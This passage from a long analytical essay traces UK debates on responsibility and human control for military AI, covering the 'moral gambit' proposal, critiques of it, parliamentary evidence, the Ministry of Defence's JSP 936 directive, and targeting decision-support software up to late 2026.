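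Taddeo and Blanchard then find the usual ways of assigning responsibility inadequate for these weapons, including the linear and radial approaches, which Taddeo had endorsed for other uses of AI a year before. The linear approach assumes that commanders know more than their subordinates. But details about a particular weapon in a particular place tend to get lost on the way up the chain of command, and a general may understand the risk less well than a sergeant who has worked with the machine. Holding commanders responsible for their subordinates' misconduct also assumes that they could have foreseen and prevented it, which may be impossible with an adaptive weapon.

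The radial approach gives everyone a reason to be careful, but it does not aim to blame anybody, and Taddeo and Blanchard consider blame and praise essential to any remedy for the harm these weapons can do. They also oppose holding officials responsible merely because of their post, since that responsibility would be nominal and could make the official a scapegoat.

They look instead for *meaningful moral responsibility*, which belongs to an individual. She must have had enough information for it to be fair to hold her responsible, and she must accept praise or blame as a judgement of her own character. She cannot foresee everything the weapon might do, so she has to take a *moral gambit* by accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever happens and hoping that nothing goes wrong. Nobody can order her to do this, and holding a rank does not mean she has done it. The people who design and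 develop the weapon must take the gambit too.

An officer might, for example, be in charge of an autonomous patrol boat that guards a harbour by fouling the propellers of suspicious vessels. She has studied the test results and knows that the boat may misclassify a type of vessel it has never encountered. She decides to use it anyway, and it stops a ferry, which drifts onto rocks, breaking several passengers' bones. She neither intended nor foresaw this, but she is to blame because she knew that something like it could happen and agreed to answer for it. If a superior had ordered her to launch the boat, the superior would have taken the gamble, because she would have had no choice.

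Taddeo and Blanchard make eight recommendations to help people decide whether to take the gamble. Most concern what an officer would need to know before deciding. Armed forces should buy systems whose workings people can interpret, assess how predictable those systems are, keep traceable records, and train decision-makers in both the technology and the place where they will use it. Taddeo and Blanchard also want every use to have a justification and safeguards against killing anyone, with redress for mistakes and regular ethical audits afterwards.

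The ministry's duty holders also accept responsibility in advance, but they should do so only if satisfied with the control they will have. Someone who takes the moral gambit accepts responsibility knowing that her control will be incomplete. The proposal gives a more candid account of the technology but puts a heavier burden on her. An officer may be formally free to refuse and still expect refusal to damage her career. Taddeo and Blanchard insist that the choice be voluntary, but their recommendations do not include protection for officers who refuse.

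### Why the gamble stops at lethal weapons

Taddeo and Blanchard allow the moral gambit only for weapons meant to destroy equipment or incapacitate people without killing or permanently injuring them. With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives, and her willingness to take the blame would not make that acceptable.

Taddeo and Blanchard argue that using a weapon that may unpredictably select civilians as targets does not respect the principle of distinction, which protects civilians from attack at all times. Soldiers are a harder case, since many just war theorists hold that combatants give up their right not to be killed. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this for the sake of argument, but reply that soldiers give up the right on certain terms, one of which is that the enemy will take their lives intentionally and not through a machine's unintended behaviour. They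 concede that a desperate struggle for national survival might conceivably make lethal autonomous weapons necessary, but consider this implausible.

The argument about soldiers is the weaker one. Artillery crews also kill soldiers they never saw or specifically meant to hit, and few people think this breaches the terms on which soldiers fight. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that the crew at least chose the target, whereas an autonomous weapon might select one that nobody intended. But then their objection depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. They do limit it to weapons that select human targets unpredictably, so it might not apply to a weapon that selected its targets reliably enough.

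Taddeo and Blanchard's distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also awkward, because it depends on the weapon's purpose. A ship's defence system that shoots down missiles destroys equipment, so a captain could take the gamble. If the same system fired at a crewed aircraft, it would presumably count as lethal, and she could not. A non-lethal weapon can also kill by accident. Taddeo and Blanchard respond that armed forces must reduce this risk to the lowest possible level, but they do not say what level would be acceptable.

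The ministry's policy is more permissive than Taddeo and Blanchard's. Officials said that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but they did not rule out weapons that select and attack targets within limits that people have set. Taddeo and Blanchard count a weapon as autonomous even if a person supervises it, so they would forbid some lethal systems that the policy could allow. They disagree with the ministry on this even though their work received money from Dstl.

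### An objection from military practice

In *A Moral Bind*, Chomanski (2023) accepts the ban on lethal systems for the sake of argument and asks what would happen to an officer who took the gamble and lost. He thinks moral responsibility means little inside an institution unless the officer faces a consequence such as a trial, a demotion or a damaged reputation, and armed forces seldom impose such consequences.

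Chomanski's main example is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but in December it decided to punish nobody. He also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relied heavily on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders decide whether a case went to trial. He sees little reason to expect an army that punishes nobody for ten deaths to pursue an officer over injuries or wrecked property. Responsibility would stay nominal, which is the fault that Taddeo and Blanchard find in rival proposals.

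If armed forces did enforce responsibility, Chomanski expects the opposite problem. Officers would fear blame for using a weapon more than blame for not using it, and might not use it even when it could save lives. He compares them with American drug regulators. In the early 1980s, a team at the Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

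The Kabul case seriously weakens the proposal. Taddeo and Blanchard recommend audits and redress, but an armed force that protects its own people could carry out both without blaming anyone. Chomanski reasonably rejects the defence that they describe an ideal for imperfect institutions to aim at, because their recommendations are for real armed forces. But his evidence of leniency is mostly American, and a country with more independent military prosecutors might be less lenient.

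The worry about excessive caution is less damaging. Chomanski admits that drug regulators, which exist to protect health, face different pressures from armed forces, which exist to win wars. Taddeo and Blanchard also want the prospect of blame to make people careful. Chomanski concludes only that supporters of the moral gambit need to find out which mistakes it would encourage, not that they should abandon it.

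### Evidence to the House of Lords in 2023

Taddeo and Blanchard appeared together before the House of Lords committee in April 2023. Taddeo explained the responsibility gap much as they had in their paper, and argued that better knowledge of AI systems would not close it, because the systems are intrinsically unpredictable. She feared that officers might have to answer for machines they could neither control nor understand.

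Lord Houghton, a former soldier, gave the example of a ship that defends itself automatically. Neither witness objected. Taddeo replied that the risks are small where people control the conditions, and gave submarine warfare as another example. Blanchard said that a system is likely to identify an incoming projectile correctly if it is metal and moving at 600 miles per hour. Taddeo was far more worried about city streets, as in Ukraine. She said she was not dogmatically against autonomous weapons and was open to compromise.

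This sounds milder than the paper, especially because submarines have crews. The two are consistent only if the objection to lethal weapons weakens as the weapons become more predictable. In that case, the ban amounts to a judgement about where people can use such weapons with confidence.

Blanchard also questioned whether existing legal reviews were adequate for weapons that change after approval. The US Department of Defense requires a new review after a "substantial" change, but he pointed out that the department had not defined the word. He thought much work remained on applying the principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

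Ramchurn, the AI professor on the panel, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 25 May that it is irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that decide in less than a second (transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). He also warned that operators grow complacent during long, quiet periods and are unprepared when a crisis comes, and that machines can influence people's choices without their noticing. These are serious problems for the 2021 paper's minimal control, which relies on an alert supervisor. Ramchurn preferred to vary a machine's independence with the risk, so that it might ask permission before acting, act and then report, or act without reporting.

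Ramchurn admitted that researchers were "struggling a bit" with the question of who is responsible when a machine does something unlawful. He thought the public should help to answer it, and recommended a council to bring together the public, the ministry and experts from several fields.

Moyes, who appeared on 8 June, wanted new international rules. He accepted existing missile defences as effectively controlled, although their sensors determine exactly when and where they fire, according to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems* (2023) for that session. In line with his 2016 paper, he was less comfortable with the HAROP, a munition that can fly over an area for a long time searching for targets. He would ban weapons that keep learning what to attack after launch.

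Moyes argues that users must understand what will trigger a weapon and be able to limit where and for how long it operates. On this point he is closer to the ministry's emphasis on operational parameters than to the 2021 paper's emphasis on a supervisor. He told the committee that he did not feel "a million miles away" from British officials, and that he differed from them mainly on the need for international rules.

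Moyes also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. He told the committee that sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people autonomously, although nobody was using them that way. Lord Hamilton asked whether he would still ban the South's guns if North Korea built identical ones, and Moyes thought he would. He finds it dehumanising to reduce people to data and kill them without anyone deciding to use force against a particular person. His prohibition is nearly the same as Taddeo and Blanchard's, but his argument for it is stronger because greater accuracy would not weaken it.

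When the Lords also asked about the panel, Taddeo saw no contradiction in its exclusion from policy on autonomous weapons, since officials had created it to advise on the principles. The exclusion had kept one topic from dominating the discussion. In July 2022 the panel's members had broadly agreed that it should remain a community of experts, partly to protect their independence.

The committee heard 35 witnesses and published its report in December 2023. According to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), the committee concluded that the ministry's aspiration to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality", and said it had yet to find the transparency and challenge the ministry had promised, although officials had by then decided to publish the panel's minutes.

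## 2024 to 2026: turning principles into practice

In July 2023, three months after Blanchard told the House of Lords committee that much work remained on applying the ministry's principles, he and Taddeo submitted two papers on how to apply them. They wrote both with Christopher Thomas of the Oxford Internet Institute, again with Dstl funding. The papers appeared in early 2024. One sets out a method for turning principles into requirements, and the other describes the ethical choices that any such method involves. Taddeo declared her seat on the panel in the method paper. The second paper, published in a different journal, discloses the Dstl funding but declares no conflict of interest. David McNeish, who was at Dstl when he co-wrote the 2021 paper, commented on a draft of the method.

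### An independent board

Ethical principles may have little effect on the people who should follow them. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, cite a 2018 survey that asked software engineering students and professional developers about hypothetical cases. The survey found no statistically significant difference between the answers of those who had seen a code of ethics and those who had not. Showing people a code before a questionnaire is a weak test of what an enforced code could do, but the result suggests that somebody has to spell out what a principle requires.

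The authors give this job to a board independent of the defence institution. Between them, its members would know AI, military ethics, just war theory, international law and the institution's own procedures. They would include people from the armed forces, technology companies, civil society and bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, partly to represent noncombatants.

Independence is meant to prevent two abuses. A project team that interprets a principle for itself may choose the most convenient reading. An institution may also adopt a principle and leave its employees to work out what it means, which the authors call *ethics devolution*. An engineer who must choose between a more robust program and a more transparent one then makes a moral decision for the whole institution, perhaps without the expertise or time.

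Members of the board would debate each question until they found a rule that everyone affected could accept as fair, a procedure taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. This is optimistic, because a missile manufacturer and a humanitarian organisation could both argue in good faith and still disagree about how much risk to civilians a new system justifies. The proposal includes no procedure for resolving a deadlock.

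The board would work in three steps:

1. *Abstraction.* The board maps the life of an AI system, with the people accountable at each step and the ethical risks that can arise there.
2. *Interpretation.* It works out what each principle requires at each step.
3. *Balancing.* It decides which requirement takes precedence when two of them conflict, and how strictly a project must meet each one.

"Abstraction" comes from computer science, where a *level of abstraction* is the set of features an observer picks out for a particular purpose. An engineer may look at a car's shape and weight and a buyer at its colour, and neither view is wrong. For ethical purposes, the paper divides a system's life into procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It adds procurement to an existing five-stage model because the decision to acquire a system can be a mistake before anyone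 has designed it.

For the second step, they borrow a method judges use to interpret constitutions, which also consist of broad principles. The board would identify the values a principle protects, then choose requirements that protect them in practice. They call this *teleological* interpretation, meaning interpretation by purpose. They reject a purely literal reading because it can defeat a principle's aim. They also give little weight to the drafters' intentions, since the officials who write AI principles are not a legislature and do not speak for the public. The board could still consult drafting papers to clarify a principle's purpose. For the 2022 principles, those papers would presumably include the panel's minutes from March 2021, parts of which officials have blacked out.

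### Human-centricity at the procurement stage

Taddeo and colleagues demonstrate the method on the ministry's principle of human-centricity. They take its purpose to be respect for the people whom an AI system affects, even the targets of military action, and for the environment, balanced against military necessity. They then suggest what a board might demand before a project could move from procurement to design:

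- an analysis of the ethical risks, with an effective plan for reducing them;
- a cost-benefit analysis showing that the system has military or organisational value and that any breaches of rights would be proportionate;
- evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives;
- evidence that the supplier is transparent, keeps traceable records and has not withheld necessary information in the past.

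These requirements are only illustrations, since no such board produced them, but they show how much power an interpreter has. The ministry's text mentions environmental impacts as one of several "wider concerns". Under the third requirement, the greenest system wins, and a ministry lawyer could reasonably object that nobody agreed to such a rule.

The example also shows that careful interpretation cannot fully make up for something that the drafters of a principle left out. Earlier, the paper applies the same method to its authors' own 2021 principle, "justified and overridable uses". The result is a similar risk analysis and cost-benefit analysis, plus a requirement that designers specify how people can override the system. This requirement disappears when the paper turns to human-centricity, because the ministry's principle does not mention overriding anything. A board could perhaps recover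 it from the ministry's principle of responsibility.

The balancing step depends on which of the 2021 paper's three categories the system's purpose falls into. Suppose a company offers the ministry one program that predicts which lorries need repairs and another that ranks possible targets, and refuses to disclose how it developed either. The two programs might be equally likely to open a responsibility gap. The worst result of using the lorry program is probably a breakdown, so the board might accept it if mechanics check its predictions. Because people could die if the ministry used the targeting program, the board would have very little tolerance for the supplier's secrecy. The authors suggest that a standard set of requirements could cover systems below a certain level of risk, so that the board would not have to examine every purchase.

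Taddeo's book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Oxford University Press) covers the same three purposes in turn: support, cyber operations and weapons. It also has a chapter on the moral gambit.

### Choices that look technical

Guidance for engineers often takes the form of a checklist. The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, asks project teams whether they have identified the "stakeholders" in a system. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, point out that a team cannot answer this without criteria for who counts as a stakeholder. For a surveillance drone, the team would have to decide whether to include the people living under it or only the soldiers who fly it. The paper reviews the literature on AI governance and identifies five areas in which such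 choices affect the ethical result.

| Choice | Trade-off |
|---|---|
| How to divide up a system's life | With too few stages, risks go unnoticed; with too many, the guidance becomes unwieldy and soon goes out of date |
| Whom to involve | A wider group represents the public better but is harder to involve meaningfully, especially when information is secret |
| What accountability is for | Checks before use help to align a system with ethical standards; reports afterwards do more for openness and public trust |
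| How to audit | Internal auditors have better access to information; external auditors are more impartial |
| How much to disclose | Disclosure helps people to find mistakes and the reasons for them, but some military information is sensitive |

The second row is a difficulty for the authors' own board. Its members would have to discuss a system in detail to reach a justified agreement, and some of the people who most need a voice would be least likely to get security clearance. Blanchard and his co-authors acknowledge the problem of secrecy but do not solve it. They usefully suggest that a ministry that cannot release information about a system could still publish its criteria for deciding what to withhold.

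They also warn against relying on numbers in an audit. It is useful to test whether a face-recognition program makes equally few mistakes with every ethnic group, but the test would not show whether soldiers should use the program on a crowd of protesters.

Blanchard and colleagues, in discussing accountability, give the reasoning that the minutes leave out of Taddeo's March 2021 objection. They argue that accountability is scrutiny from outside, whereas moral responsibility concerns a person's own agency, so an institution that closes an accountability gap may still have a responsibility gap.

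### What the ministry built

The ministry turned its principles into internal rules with a directive, Joint Service Publication 936, which covers every defence project that includes AI. The published version, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), distinguishes what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Like the academics' method, it follows a system from planning and requirements to testing and use.

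The directive is less strict than it looks. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This is realistic for a department that already had many AI projects under way. But Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas treat a requirement as a condition that a project must meet before it continues, so a plan to meet it later would not be enough.

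Officials also declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, writing that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. They accepted that some concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thought it much more likely that a team could do so by following the directive. The Ministry of Defence would therefore ask how an autonomous weapon intended to kill works and who controls it. Taddeo and Blanchard disagree with this approach in their moral gambit paper, which rules out such weapons however well they are built.

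The directive bases the whole policy on "meaningful human control", a term the campaign group Article 36 coined, and says people exercise it through "context-appropriate human involvement", the ministry's own term. It sets no minimum level of control, whereas the 2021 paper had tried to set one by requiring a supervisor who understands a system and can unplug it in time. In October 2025, officials appeared to tie the need for human intervention to the legal obligations of each person's role, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). If so, an intervention that is morally desirable but not legally required could be treated as unnecessary.

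To carry out the directive, each part of the ministry has a *Responsible AI Senior Officer*. In October 2025 there were 17 such parts, including the Army, Dstl and the state-owned steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The officer makes sure that the organisation has suitable rules, training and ways to report serious risks to senior staff. The officer also submits an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check. These officers do not build, test or certify AI systems, and may delegate some duties to specialists. People at the local level manage most risks.

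The arrangement therefore relies heavily on employees, which was the concern about ethics devolution. Responsibility is not purely devolved, because the directive gives staff common rules, and central teams provide advice, a framework for assessing ethical risk and lists of questions to ask about a system. Employees also have a practical advantage over an outside board, since an officer in the Navy knows which programs the Navy is using, but she works for the organisation whose conduct she assesses.

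Officials drew mostly encouraging conclusions from the first statements. They reported that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but described the ministry's implementation as "at a formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. Much of the evidence for the encouraging conclusions comes from the organisations themselves.

None of these arrangements matches the independent board described in the 2024 paper. The ethics panel comes closest, because it includes academics, industry representatives and a campaigner, and has reviewed draft policy and real case studies. The Ministry of Defence credits it with "constructive challenge", but it can only advise, and it had met only ten times by October 2025. The board could rule on whether a project had met its requirements, where the institution allowed it. That would be much nearer to the body with a veto that Taddeo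 had asked for in her evidence to the Lords.

More than half of the 17 organisations had introduced guidance and training in AI ethics by October 2025. Whetham's AI ethics cards are short teaching materials on the subject. One card, *The UK's AI Principles*, opens with the question of what the ministry's principles are and why it has them. It then explains that they apply from "battlespace to back office" and presents them as a guide for anyone creating a system. The card is a good way to start a conversation among officers or engineers who have never read the policy. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas also want staff trained to recognise ethical problems, but would leave the hard decisions to the board.

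### Software that recommends targets

On 3 December 2025, Blanchard, who had by then moved to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, presented to the panel his 2025 paper comparing autonomous weapons with decision support systems in military targeting. Decision support systems might, for example, sort through surveillance data and suggest what to attack.

The software can fail because its data is poor, because an enemy deceives it, or because it is used in surroundings it was not trained for. It might then label a civilian as a fighter. But according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, Blanchard argued that harm follows only if a person believes the false information and acts on it. Efforts to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. This depends on the conditions they work in, what the system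 allows them to do, and how the armed forces have arranged control over it.

An analyst might have ten minutes to review thirty buildings that a program has marked as probable command posts, one of which is actually a clinic with a radio mast. She has a fair chance of catching the mistake if she can see the images behind each score and remove a building from the list on her own authority. If she sees only a score of 0.9 and needs a superior's permission to disagree, she probably will not catch it. A human makes the decision in both cases, so both would satisfy a rule that requires only that.

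The minimal control in the 2021 paper does not fit this case well. The analyst could unplug the program at any moment, but she still would not know which building is the clinic. She needs a reason to doubt the recommendation, and enough time and authority to act on that doubt. Blanchard's test is therefore better suited to decision support.

It works less well for omissions. If the program fails to show the analyst a report that families are sheltering in a real command post, nothing on her screen looks wrong and she has no output to challenge. She could find the omission only by checking sources outside the program, which is the work it was supposed to save her.

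Panel members also thought that debate about decision support focused on individual systems and missed a long-term danger. If armed forces increasingly carry out legal checks and ethical reviews through software, and design those reviews around what the software requires, human oversight could become secondary to the technology. This could happen gradually, without any single purchase causing it, if officers get used to asking only the questions the software includes.

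Members also pointed out that software used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. This recalls Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, who bombed a target that other people had assessed hours earlier. If software now does part of that assessment, a check at the moment of attack will come too late to examine the software's contribution. One suggestion was that future doctrine should track where AI has informed the many smaller steps and how people checked them. Such a record would help an inquiry, but it would help the pilot only if somebody could act on it before take-off.

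In a separate discussion, members asked the ministry to set up ways for people to disagree with a machine. The 2021 paper had criticised the American principles for leaving this out. Taddeo was at the meeting, but the minutes do not show who raised the point.

### The position in late 2026

The panel held its eleventh meeting in December 2025, its first since February. Officials wanted advice on updating their policy on responsible AI, which dated from before ChatGPT. Members asked for more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI, and to *agentic* AI, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They also told the ministry that it could make more use of the panel by holding meetings more often. The secretariat agreed to draw up a plan for regular meetings.

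Members also recommended that the ministry present ethics as an "enabler", because clear boundaries let people decide confidently and progress faster. Officials had made a similar case in the 2024 directive. A dispute over targeting in 2026 showed the limits of this idea.

The dispute concerns the Digital Targeting Web, a British project to connect sensors and weapons so that commanders can choose and attack targets faster. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a series of interconnected systems, with the first elements due in 2026. POST compares it with Ukraine's DELTA, although the two differ in structure and purpose. The Ukrainian government said DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, about one every 43 seconds. Many units share that work, but the rate gives some idea of how little time a reviewer might have.

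In August 2026, Robert Tollast, Noah Sylvia and Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, called for robust safeguards alongside faster targeting in RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*. According to the UK Defence Journal, they thought that one of the principles the project's team adopted was based on a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. They argued that legal and ethical checks cannot speed up targeting, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object.

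They are right about the moment of attack, because a legal review can stop a bad strike only if it can also delay one. The panel's point holds better for procurement, where a company that knows the ministry's rules in advance may waste less time on a system that the ministry will reject. Officials say the directive has already helped suppliers in this way. People go wrong when they apply this argument about buying software to the use of force.

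By October, a new government had strengthened its commitment to military AI, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) called for accompanying limits in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. On 13 November, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on plans for targeting that would be "autonomous by default, human by exception". Taken literally, the phrase makes human control depend on who decides what counts as an exception. A commander who sets the conditions beforehand, as a ship's captain does for its missile defences, may keep a good deal of control. If the software determines when to alert a person, it can fail to do so, and someone who might have stopped the attack would not know about it.

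The ministry created the panel for this kind of question. But according to the Bureau, the panel had not met since December 2025, and the ministry intended to replace it.
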